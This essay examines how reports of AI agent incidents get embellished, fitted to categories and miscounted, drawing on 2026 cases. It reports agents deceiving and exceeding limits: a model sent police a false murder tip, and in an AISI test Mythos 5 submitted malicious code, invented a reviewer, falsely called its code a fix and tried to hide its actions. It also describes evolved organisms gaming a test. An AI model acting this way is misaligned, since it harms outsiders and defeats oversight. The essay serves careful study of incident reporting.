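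Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the text, in which the model wrote that it might have information, said "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street mentioned on the page. A Russian article, iXBT's *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), quotes the model as saying that it "may have seen a person connected with the murder under investigation". The tip contained no such statement. The invented quotation overstates the person's link to the murder and makes the model sound less certain of the sighting than it did in the tip.

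According to the passage of Anthropic's report that The Pulse of NH quotes, Claude's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Search Engine Journal reports that in a different evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission but sent the forms anyway, apparently because it expected another confirmation page.

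UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* first mentions the instruction not to submit forms, then says the murder page came up "during one test", which makes the tip look like disobedience. A developer who accepted this account would look for the wrong fix. If the model had ignored a clear instruction, the developer would need to examine its training. In fact, the instructions had a gap that someone could close in a minute, although a developer might still want a model that doesn't need to be told.

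Accounts of the visa applications went wrong in more ways, probably because Anthropic had published less about them. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), a State Department official confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, dates them to "May and August 2026", and readers could make the same mistake from accounts that give only the two months. Cross's dates would mean that some of the forms went in after Anthropic disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had attacked real systems. The official's dates would mean that nearly all the forms had gone unreported for more than a year. Either would be fair grounds for criticism, but only the official's dates have a source.

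izvestia.kiev.ua's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, in Ukrainian, has Haiku 4.5 filing all 20 applications as a result of the same test that produced the police tip. None of the other accounts supports this. But the more common version also involves an inference. Hoefer, Cross and others connect the 20 applications with a case in Anthropic's report in which a practice copy of a government form was unavailable and a model used the real one. PJ Media points out that Anthropic did not identify the agency in that case, and that the State Department supplied its numbers separately. The two accounts probably do describe the same events, but a careful writer would say "probably".

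Several accounts also supply a motive. Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have been producing example content for its task and not trying to mislead anyone, but said its view might change with further analysis. The US government's new AI task force went much further, calling the incidents unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and nothing published about these cases establishes one. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), is accurate on most points and distinguishes the two kinds of form, but it describes AI models as "manipulating" websites. That word is reasonable for exploiting a flaw in a server, but it suggests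 too much cunning when applied to filling in a public form.

PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, by a law professor, is one of the best short accounts of the test, but it stretches Anthropic's explanation too far. Anthropic had attributed most of its cases to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The article drops the "most" and attributes "these incidents" to persistence. Persistence doesn't explain the tip, whatever category it ended up in, because nothing blocked Claude's access to the police form.

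Anthropic's wording errs in the other direction, by leaving out too much. Its list of behaviours includes "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have", which is accurate but too vague to show what was wrong with the police tip. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, the police described an AI system presenting "fabricated information" as coming from someone who knew about a killing. That description is longer, but a reader learns what happened. Anthropic's claim of "minimal real-world impact" is easier to defend, because the tip was marked as spam and no investigator received it. But the claim describes the outcome, and readers could easily mistake it for a description of the conduct.

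The police made one error in Anthropic's favour, which was to understate its delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that they called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By the police's own dates, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip of 18 July and another nine to report it, so PJ Media's "nearly three months" is closer. PhillyVoice and UA.News report that Anthropic informed the police on 8 October instead of 7 October, probably because they used the date of a meeting held the day after the first contact.

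### Summaries written by machines

People increasingly learn about reports from AI summaries, which tend to draw broader conclusions than the original. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. A summary overgeneralised if, for instance, it turned a finding about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general, or changed "the treatment was effective" to "the treatment is effective". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking for accuracy did not solve the problem and could make it worse.

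Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine summaries with summaries by human experts. They described the machine summaries as nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations, but the figure behind this, 4.85, is an odds ratio. If 30% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the machine summaries had, a little over twice the share. The effect is large either way, but the wording shows how a summary can overstate a result without inventing a number.

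The models tested date from 2025 or earlier and were summarising science, so the rates may be quite different for current models and incident reports. But the same kind of error can easily occur in summaries of incidents. A few small changes turn "Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in one test" into "Claude submits false tips". Newer models can also make cruder mistakes. In the Hugging Face investigation, the AI reader reported differences that weren't there. A summary is fine for deciding whether to read a report, but nobody should quote one as evidence of what an agent did.

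### In defence of stories

Incident reports should still include stories, not only tables, because people remember stories and act on them. An engineer who has heard about the tanks may well check the lighting in a set of photographs, but a paragraph about unrepresentative data might not prompt that check. One person who retold the tank story in 1998 admitted that it might be apocryphal and wrote that this "doesn't really matter", because it illustrated the problem so well.

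Invented details matter once someone wants to act on them, because an invented story can't show which test to run. The versions of the tank story disagree about whether the network failed on more photographs of the same kind or on photographs from elsewhere. In the first case, the network has memorised its examples, and testing it on photographs held back from training would reveal this. In the second, the held-back photographs have the same flaw as the rest, so only new photographs from another source would reveal the problem.

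Writers also don't need to invent anything. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of colleagues, 2018) collects stories that researchers had been telling each other for years about programs that evolve by mutation and selection. Lehman and his colleagues got the accounts first-hand from the people who had done the experiments, and checked them.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and removed any that had sped up. Reproduction rates rose anyway. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs.

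This story is as memorable as the tank story, and "playing dead" is as humanlike a description as those Summerfield and colleagues criticize. But the phrase does no harm here because the account also explains the mechanism. A reader can see that the organisms could do this without planning to deceive Ofria, because their inputs differed between the test and the normal environment, and that the obvious next step was to vary those inputs. The collection can't show how often such cases occur, since researchers contributed the ones that had surprised them, but it does show that a good anecdote can have a named witness and survive checking.

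### Marking each sentence

A writer can catch most embellishment by marking each claim in a draft as observed, inferred or supplied. A claim is observed if a transcript, a server log, the form the police received or another record shows it. It is inferred if someone concluded it from records, and the text should say who concluded it and from which records. It is supplied if nobody can point to a record or an inference that supports it. The writer should note the record behind each observed or inferred claim next to its mark.

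The results for part of the PhillyVoice article are below. The article is a good test because it is careful, and most of it passes.

| Claim in the article | Mark | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions listed things the model must never do | Observed | The instructions, as Anthropic described them |
| Submitting a form was not on the list | Observed | The same |
| "So, the model wrote a plausible-sounding tip" | Tip observed, "so" inferred | The text of the tip; for "so", only the order of events |
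| The model left the name and contact boxes blank | Observed | Anthropic's report |
| The tip was sample content, not meant to mislead police | Inferred, by Anthropic | The transcript of the run |
| The model treated the list as the full boundary of acceptable behaviour | Supplied | Nothing cited |
| The model has no common sense to fall back on | Supplied | Nothing cited |

The word "so", which is easy to miss, makes the gap in the instructions the reason for the tip. That is plausible, but the model might have sent the tip even if the instructions had prohibited it. Replaying the run with that prohibition added would help settle the question. The last claim is also doubtful, because a model can have the relevant knowledge and still do something it shouldn't. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 usually wrote that its attack would be harmful and then attacked anyway.

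Some words deserve suspicion wherever they appear because they nearly always express an inference. These include "decided", "wanted", "realised", "tried to" and "in order to", as well as "only", "simply" and "mistakenly", which also make an act look more innocent. Quoted text has to match the record word for word or be clearly labelled as a translation. A writer who has added a claim without evidence doesn't always have to remove it, and may instead find a record that supports it or present it openly as a guess.

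Marking sentences can't reveal what is missing. Every sentence in a story about Claude blackmailing an executive could describe something observed, and readers would still get the wrong idea if the writer never mentioned that the executive was fictional. The writer therefore needs to check separately that the account still includes the instructions, tools, permissions and test setting, and that facts from one run have not ended up in the description of another. Replacing each general phrase with what the record shows helps catch wording that is too mild. For example, "submitted a sensitive form" becomes "sent the police an invented witness statement about a murder".

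Most readers can't see the transcripts, so they have to trace a claim back to the earliest account by someone who could see them. For the police tip, that takes a few minutes, since Anthropic and the police both published statements. If tracing a claim leads only to another news story, as it does from UA.News to Ars Technica, the claim may still be true, but the second outlet adds no evidence by repeating it.

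## How cases get bent to fit a category, a cause or a moral

An account can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. After AISI disclosed its incident, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, issued a short statement on the power of AI, the need for safeguards and real-time oversight, and basic security habits. According to Martin, in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, news outlets widely reported the part about AI's power and ignored the part about security habits. They didn't need to misquote Whitehouse to leave readers with a warning about powerful AI but without the advice they could have used.

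Rule-fitting means selecting or bending the facts of a case until it illustrates a category, cause or moral chosen beforehand. It differs from embellishment, which adds something the evidence doesn't support, because every statement in a rule-fitted account may be true. All writers have to leave things out, but an omission matters when the missing fact would have changed the reader's conclusion. Writers and readers can check this by putting the fact back and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. Martin thought the passage on real-time oversight was the most important, and it is also the one that best supports his argument.

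### Fitting a case to a classification

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the database's collection of over 750 incidents and two classification schemes that annotators had applied to some of them. CSET's scheme, applied to 214 incidents, records the kind of harm. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme (GMF), applied to 188, records what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault led to the harm.

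Four kinds of incident were hard to record as neat entries. Some have no clear start or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty component came into use, and the harm went on for years as children went into foster care. An editor could file this as one incident or as one per family. Other failures repeat, as when a translation system produces the same biased sentence for thousands of people. Some harms are visible only across a whole society. YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud most heavily to people who already doubted the election, but it is hard to identify one viewer who was harmed. In other cases, some facts can never be recovered, because the logs are gone or because nobody can establish what would have happened without the AI system.

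The editors mostly adjusted their categories to suit the cases. They proposed grouping repeats as "variants" of a known incident when the causes, harms and systems match. They put harms that haven't happened yet into a separate class of "issues", which they plan to align with the OECD's hazards. They accept society-wide harms, though they admit these are the hardest to compare. Under GMF, annotators mark each finding as "known" or "potential", copy the passage they relied on and record their reasoning, so that a later editor can revise the decision.

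Variants are the weakest of these solutions because an editor can't rule that two events share a cause without knowing what caused each, and press reports seldom give the causes. Leaving some boxes empty was probably the most useful decision. A deepfake that fools voters has worked as its maker intended, so there may be no technical failure to record, and Paeth and colleagues accept that GMF need not cover such cases. An annotator who had to enter something might write "inadequate safeguards", and later readers would count a fault that nobody had found.

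### What an incident looks like and what produced it

Events that look alike can have different causes. Ezell and colleagues mention two self-driving car accidents, one caused by sudden braking and the other by a misread stop sign. Both examples appear to come from Tesla cases that Paeth and colleagues discuss.

Writers seem to have tidied even this example. The database entry that Paeth and colleagues cite for the stop sign is titled "Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light", which mentions neither a stop sign nor a crash. The point about different causes still holds, but the retold pair illustrates it more neatly than the original entries did.

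Anthropic's incidents are a better-documented example. In each, a model got online through a misconfiguration and attacked a real organisation, so a database could reasonably give them all the same label. But Anthropic gave different ratings to the three models it studied closely, based on how they had dealt with signs that their surroundings were real. The ratings ran from red (more concerning) to green. Mythos 5 got red and the internal research model got yellow. Opus 4.7 got green because its mistake was about permission, and it had accepted that its target was real.

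Events that look different can also share a cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates the company's own incidents, in which its models got online by accident, from AISI's, in which the testers had allowed internet access. That distinction is right for people configuring the network, but for people training Mythos 5, it matters more that the model showed similar biased reasoning in both settings.

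A label can also make cases seem more alike than they are. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss of control. It describes the recent cases together as ones in which a model "broke through the boundaries it was meant to stay within". That fits OpenAI's agents, which found a way out of containment. It fits AISI's agents only if "boundaries" means the limits the testers had in mind, because internet access was open and no agent left the sandbox. A reader can catch this by checking a phrase that covers several cases against each one separately. If it is literally true of only one or two, the category has probably shaped the description.

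### Fitting a case to a favoured cause

Investigators in older fields have studied how their assumptions affect the causes they find. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined the accident models behind eight accident investigation manuals. An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight manuals used complex linear models, in which several conditions combine along a path of causes and effects that ends in the accident. The manuals generally considered human, technical, organisational and informational factors.

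Lundberg and colleagues concluded that the causes found in an investigation reflect the assumptions of its model. Those causes then typically become the list of problems to fix, so an assumption in a manual can determine what an organisation repairs. A method used by the Swedish nuclear industry suggests how this might happen. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) reports that the industry had used the method since the 1990s and that its principle was to give human, organisational and technical factors equal attention. This discourages investigators from blaming the operator out of habit. But when an incident was almost entirely a technical fault, they still have to fill in the human and organisational headings.

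Manuals show only what investigators are supposed to look for, and experienced investigators may ignore them. In *One event, three investigations*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) looked at finished reports instead. In October 2010, a patient recovering from heart surgery in a Swedish hospital moved to another unit because intensive care was running short of beds. Staff there connected a monitor for irregular heartbeats, but during the night a nurse on a routine check found the patient lifeless.

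Three organizations investigated the death. The hospital took 4 months and wrote 14 pages, the health regulator took 24 months and wrote 18, and the national accident investigation authority took 33 months and wrote 81. All three attributed the death to departures from normal practice that were close to it in time and place, although Wrigstad and colleagues had thought that organizations with different purposes might explain it differently.

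The simplest explanation of this agreement is that all three were right. Wrigstad and colleagues also started from a model of their own, that investigators choose causes rather than find them. They searched the reports for explanations the investigators had not pursued, so they too may have found what they were looking for. Still, the longest investigation took 29 months more than the shortest and arrived at the same kind of cause, so more time and a separate institution evidently don't guarantee a wider search.

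If investigators always find the causes they expect, accidents can't correct their expectations. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that major accidents have proved safety models wrong, but only until someone explained each accident in hindsight as fitting an existing paradigm.

"Human error" is the classic favoured cause. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2017) contrasts investigators who treat it as their conclusion with those who treat it as a symptom and then ask about people's tools, tasks and organisation. People who investigate AI incidents can stop short in the same way at "misconfiguration", which puts the cause in the test environment, or "misalignment", which puts it in the model. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and in September it described them as misalignment. The September description is much better supported, but misalignment is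 still a symptom in Dekker's sense, because it doesn't explain how the model came to reason that way.

A reader who suspects that investigators favour a particular cause should look at other reports by the same organisation. If its investigators always blame unclear procedures, or always blame the model, whatever happened, their method may be producing the answer. It is also a bad sign if a report mentions no causes that the investigators considered and rejected. Both problems are more likely when investigators settle on a single root cause.

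### Fitting a case to a moral

Many people told the incidents of summer 2026 as one story about AI "going rogue". Obsolete wrote that "for the third week in a row" the world had learned of an organisation losing control of rogue agents. The headline of Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* also groups them. By October, The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) had listed cases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and China's Moonshot AI together as "rogue or undesired behaviour". These accounts don't necessarily hide the differences. Obsolete explained in the same passage that a contractor had given Anthropic's models internet access by mistake, but telling the incidents as one story still suggests that they all need the same remedy.

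Ciaran Martin objected to lumping the incidents together because the failures differed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also warned companies' lawyers that conflating the events "will lead to the wrong remediation". A laboratory that reads about three escapes will strengthen its sandbox. That would have helped OpenAI, but AISI's sandbox had held, and AISI needed to change how it decided to allow internet access.

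Martin did think the incidents shared one failure. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American. He wrote in his essay that nobody had been watching in any of the three cases, and that it wasn't clear anyone could have stopped the agents. He wanted every test to have live monitoring and a way to stop the agent.

This generalisation is much more useful than "going rogue", but it doesn't quite fit OpenAI's case. OpenAI's technical report, published three weeks after Martin's essay, described the alert of 27 June, after which staff let the test continue, so someone was watching at least at that point. A laboratory that installed live monitoring on Martin's advice would also need to decide which alerts require someone to stop a test.

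Martin thought "rogue" wasn't fully accurate, because the agents were pursuing tasks that people had set, but he also noted that AISI's agent had tried to conceal what it had done. He didn't think "autonomous" quite worked either, and admitted that he had no better word. He also compared the agents to small children who don't know right from wrong. That comparison is harder to accept after AISI's replays, in which Mythos 5 often answered correctly that its attack would harm a real person.

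Others drew different morals from the same events. Melanie Mitchell said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," but nobody had asked the agents to hack outsiders. Schneier saw another case of what he had been calling "genie behavior", in which a system fulfills a request by exploiting a loophole in the wording. Out-Law News reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt.

When a lesson is older than the event, the case may have been bent to fit it, and the title of IST's article openly states such a lesson. The lesson may still be right, and someone who predicted an event deserves some credit when it happens. A better test is to ask which facts would have counted against the lesson. The stunt theory does badly on this test because either outcome fits it. Its supporters could have taken serious damage as proof of the product's power, and they can take the absence of damage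 as a sign that the company staged the whole thing.

### One incident written three ways

AISI's incident supports at least three lessons. The versions below contain no invented facts, and only the last sentence of each is a recommendation.

Here is the incident written as a security lesson. AISI gave AI agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had no system built to monitor the runs, and agents acted against outsiders for up to three days before a general alarm went off. In the worst case, only a programmer's refusal kept malicious code out of a public project. Laboratories should restrict network access and monitor their tests live.

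Read as an alignment lesson, the incident is mostly about one model. Mythos 5 was supposed to find a flag on a simulated network. Coincidental keyword matches led it to two real programmers, and it wrote that GitHub was probably real. It submitted malicious code anyway and invented a second person to vouch for it. When another user called the code malicious, Mythos 5 denied this and replaced it with a new malicious version, which it described as a fix. In some runs, agents acted against outsiders even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. When Anthropic replayed the incident, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Developers should train models to act on the evidence in front of them.

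AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an older one. In some runs it gave agents on the new network the old network's instructions, so they wrongly concluded that the task had no permitted solution. The prompt told them to try different methods if the first one failed, and it didn't say outsiders were off limits. Some agents looked for a solution outside the test. The lesson for test design is that testers should check that every task is solvable and say what is off limits.

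Several of these details come from readers of AISI's technical report. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) described the keyword matches, the invented reviewer and the false fix. AISI's public post describes the fix more mildly, as the agent editing its earlier activity to appear harmless. A commenter on Schneier's article quoted the line about trying different methods and explained the mix-up of instructions. Kumari reported the comparison with the three other models.

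| Fact | Security | Alignment | Test design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet access, filters off | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| No live monitoring | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| The programmer's refusal | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Signs that the targets were real | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| Lies to the programmers | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| Differences between models | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
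| Same conduct with correct instructions | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| Wrong instructions in some runs | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| No rule against targeting outsiders | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |

Each version leaves out the facts that would weaken it most. The security version omits that most of the models stayed within the test under the same open conditions. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, while five other models took none in 44 runs. If those five had the same rate as Mythos 5 and the runs were independent, the chance of 44 clean runs would be about three in 100,000. The five may have been less capable rather than better behaved, but the choice of model clearly mattered. Someone who can't close the network because their agent needs internet access would want to know that.

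The alignment version omits the disabled filters and the missing rule about outsiders, so readers may overestimate how likely the behaviour is in an ordinary product. A tester who read only the test-design version would fix the prompts and expect the problem to disappear, although agents with correct instructions had also attacked outsiders.

AISI eventually divided its own follow-up in a similar way, publishing an update on the security of its tests on 1 October and its findings on alignment on 23 October. Near the start of the alignment paper, Järviniemi and colleagues write that alignment is only one measure, and that testers must also harden their environments so that a model couldn't cause harm even if it tried. A partial account is much less likely to mislead if it tells readers what it leaves out and where to find it.

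### Why investigators still need categories

One objection is that nobody can observe an event without categories. To count 19 unsanctioned actions, AISI's investigators had to decide where one action ended and the next began. They also had to decide what the test's scope was, because the prompt didn't fully spell it out. EZ-pdh's training text *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis Help* argues for accident models on similar grounds. A model brings order to a confusing situation and suggests how events might be related, though it can also lead investigators to discard information that doesn't fit.

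Comparison needs categories even more. After the incident, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios to measure whether a model would carry out a supply-chain attack against people unconnected with its task. Such an attack plants malicious code in software other people rely on. AISI ran eight models through the scenarios and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made these attacks in them more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI couldn't have discovered this from a collection of unique stories, because it first had to decide what would count as the same behaviour in different settings.

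This reply seems right. Investigators can't avoid categories, but they can choose ones that a case could contradict, and they can keep the facts someone else would need to classify the case differently.

### Testing the remedies

Writing the narrative before choosing a category takes almost no effort, and it makes the category's wording less likely to replace the record's. Sidhu and colleagues use a similar order in their template, which asks for observed behaviour before suspected causes. Writing the narrative first does little to stop writers from bending a case to fit a moral they favour, since all three versions of AISI's incident are narratives that don't mention a category.

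Recording the facts that don't fit would have improved each of those versions. AISI did this in its public post by adding that some agents with the right instructions had also targeted outsiders. Without that sentence, readers could easily have blamed the misconfigured prompts for everything. But writers have to notice the awkward facts first, and someone committed to an explanation tends to see them as irrelevant background. A colleague who prefers a different explanation will usually find them faster.

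It also helps to name a rival explanation, provided the writer says what evidence would distinguish it from the preferred one. Järviniemi and colleagues seriously considered whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the maintainers were simulated. They asked how consistently the model said so, how those statements related to its decision to attack, and whether the available information made them a reasonable inference. The answers mostly counted against an honest mistake, but they could have supported one. A writer can still protect a preferred explanation by choosing a weak rival, so it is better for someone who believes the rival explanation to write it.

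Two people can also classify the same case independently. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced disagreement among CSET's annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience. Disagreements show where a definition is unclear or a case fits two categories, so the database entry should keep both answers and the reasons for each.

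Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose two people each label 90% of cases "misconfiguration" at random. They will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agreed on 90% of cases, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is much weaker agreement than 90% sounds.

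Kappa can't detect an assumption that both annotators share. The three Swedish investigations found the same kind of cause, but that doesn't show whether the investigators were right or had all learned to look in the same place. Two annotators trained on the same manual have the same problem. For an agent incident, a security engineer and someone who trains models would be a better pair than two security engineers, even though they will probably agree less often.

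## What one detailed case can teach and what counts can teach

Two annotators can agree on how to classify an incident without knowing how often incidents like it happen. When AISI disclosed its incident in August 2026, it wrote that the agents' behaviour was possible, sustained and new, but that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. One closely studied run was enough to show that the behaviour was possible, but finding out how likely it is would take many runs in conditions like those of normal use, and someone who would notice the bad ones.

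Close study and counting also take up the same people's time, so an investigator who spends a month on one run can't spend that month classifying a thousand others.

### What one case can establish

Organisations often have to learn from events that are too rare for counts to be useful. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how they do it. One strategy is to experience the few events more richly, by recording more about each and considering several interpretations of it. Another is to simulate experience, by treating near misses and imagined variations on real events as if they were further cases. A "sample of fewer than one" is an accident that hasn't happened, such as a collision that two pilots narrowly avoided.

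Near misses are ambiguous, though. When a programmer refused the malicious code that AISI's agent had submitted, the refusal was evidence that code review works, but also that little else would have stopped the code. A group can easily agree on a wrong interpretation of such an event. March and colleagues wrote that organisations have to balance agreeing on an interpretation against getting it right, and that the methods organisations use don't guarantee valid knowledge, or even agreement.

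One case can also refute a universal claim. In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg gave the example of a single black swan, which disproves "all swans are white." AISI's incident refuted an assumption behind its tests. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, and explained that it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The incident showed that at least one did. It did not refute the claim that agents usually stay within a test's limits, which they did in 112 of AISI's 122 runs.

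Flyvbjerg also argued that a well-chosen case can support a generalisation. A clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents damaged workers' brains, so it looked for a workplace that followed all the safety rules. If the damage occurred even there, it probably occurred at less careful workplaces too. By the same logic, AISI's incident is weak evidence about ordinary products, because AISI opened the internet and switched off the filters. The 44 clean runs by five other models under those conditions are more informative, if those models were capable of attacking outsiders.

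Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, accepts that randomised trials are the best way to evaluate a medical treatment, but argues that somebody first has to notice something to evaluate. In the summer of 1999, doctors in New York saw a few unusual cases of brain inflammation, which, together with similar cases among crows at the zoo, led to the detection of West Nile virus. Case reports also prompted most, if not all, of a series of drug withdrawals around that time.

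A case can also reveal a mechanism, particularly when researchers can produce the event and observe it. Doctors had wondered for years how the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* spreads between people. Researchers induced vomiting in a handful of long-term carriers, and Vandenbroucke thinks this probably solved the puzzle. Similarly, replaying an agent's transcript in a few well-chosen trials can show how something happens, but not how common it is.

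Vandenbroucke explains that a single case can be informative because readers compare it with a "mental" control group, their idea of what normally happens. He therefore tells writers to state what they expected, even if only in crude numbers. This is good advice for AI incident reports, because readers' expectations vary a lot. Someone who has read hundreds of agent transcripts may find it unremarkable that an agent tried a strange route that would astonish a newcomer. If the writer says that nobody on the team had seen an agent contact a stranger in, say, 2,000 earlier runs, both readers can judge how surprising the new case is.

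### How often single cases mislead

Critics say that medical case reports emphasise the bizarre and that later research usually fails to confirm them. The only formal check that Vandenbroucke found was a 1982 review, which followed up 47 anecdotal reports of drug side effects and judged 35 of them, or 74%, "clearly correct".

That is a better record than most people would guess, but it covers only suspicions that a doctor thought worth writing up, not side effects that nobody noticed. Even a correct report doesn't show how common the side effect is. A drug that causes anaemia might do so in one patient in a hundred or one in a million.

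Effects that people notice without counting tend to be large. Vandenbroucke cites a "rule of four" from research on workplace poisons. Under this rule, people notice a hazard only if one doctor or agency sees at least four cases of a disease within a fairly short time, and the exposure makes that disease at least four times as likely. Smaller increases in common diseases go unnoticed unless someone monitors them systematically.

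The same probably holds for AI agents. Suppose the old version of a model falsely reports finishing a task in 10% of runs, and the new version does so in 13%. Nobody would notice the difference by reading transcripts, but across millions of runs it would be a serious deterioration. By the usual formula, a test would need nearly 1,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A striking case can also mislead doctors for a long time. The first published report of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, appeared in 1888 and described a young pregnant woman. Lists of possible causes included pregnancy from then on, and later case reports seemed to support this. But Vandenbroucke and three colleagues found fewer such reports than one would expect from the enormous number of women who had been pregnant since 1888. In several of the reports, the anaemia neither improved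 when the pregnancy ended nor returned with the next one. The one available series of consecutive young patients did not contain a worrying number of pregnancies either.

### What counts are for

In the anaemia example, doctors avoided being misled by a vivid exception because they had the denominator. Statistics can also provide a base rate (how often something ordinarily happens), show a trend, and compare two systems. A single case can't do any of this, no matter how thoroughly its investigators understood it. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised on a company's servers needs at least the base rate.

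Counting requires deciding in advance what to count. Frase and Dixon illustrate the drawback with two reports that American banks file about money laundering. A 1970 law required banks to file a highly structured form for every transaction over $10,000. The forms were easy to analyse, but criminals found ways to move money without triggering them. A later amendment added a "suspicious activity" report with free text and categories that officials update as new patterns emerge. These reports are messier and harder to count, but much better at catching new kinds of crime.

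An AI developer that counted only sandbox escapes would be in the same position as the banks in 1970. Its count would not have included AISI's incident, because no agent left the sandbox.

### Four numbers behind every count

Even a well-defined count of incidents mixes several quantities together. It helps to write it as a product:

reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

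Exposure is the denominator, such as the number of agent runs. The incident rate is how often a run goes wrong. The chance of detection is the share of incidents that anyone notices, and the chance of reporting is the share of those that reach whoever is counting. In this invented example, the count doubles while the agents become safer:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 20 million |
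| Incidents per million runs | 20 | 10 |
| Incidents that happened | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of detection | 25% | 40% |
| Incidents detected | 50 | 80 |
| Chance of reporting | 40% | 50% |
| Incidents reported | 20 | 40 |

A newspaper could correctly write that reported incidents had doubled, although the rate of actual incidents per run had halved. Dividing the reports by the number of runs would not reveal the improvement, because that gives two per million in both years. The reader would also need to know that monitoring and reporting had got better. Similarly, a company whose agents were causing incidents more often could publish a falling count if it ran them less and its monitoring and reporting got worse.

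All four numbers can change quickly for AI agents. Exposure rises as more people use them. Detection can change past figures as well as present ones. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident that had happened in January, so anyone plotting its incidents by month would have had to revise January's count from zero to one.

Reporting depends heavily on public attention. The OECD's incident monitor finds cases by following reputable news media, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so its figures depend partly on what journalists find interesting. Frase and Dixon warn that reports from the public tend to peak for new or high-interest subjects and then drop. The AI Incident Database ranks submitters on a leaderboard to encourage more reports. This is a sensible way to find more cases, but if it works, the count would rise even if nothing about AI had changed.

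A database of software failures shows how large this effect can be. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects public reports of outages. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) gave its size as 1,856 reports from 610 organisations, up to March 2022. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022), a talk later that year, put it at almost 10,000 reports from 613 organisations. The total rose about fivefold because the database had acquired far more reports about almost the same number of organisations, not because software had become that much less reliable in a few months. In another talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash recalled that people kept sending her more reports.

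The totals in AI databases have the same weakness. Paeth and colleagues counted over 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2024, but the difference between that number and a later total would mostly reflect how much material the editors had added. The number isn't directly comparable with the OECD's total either, because only the AI Incident Database includes near harms. Sidhu and colleagues add that no single classification scheme covers the whole AI Incident Database, so a breakdown by type describes only part of it, and any cases that annotators put in the wrong category make the breakdown less accurate.

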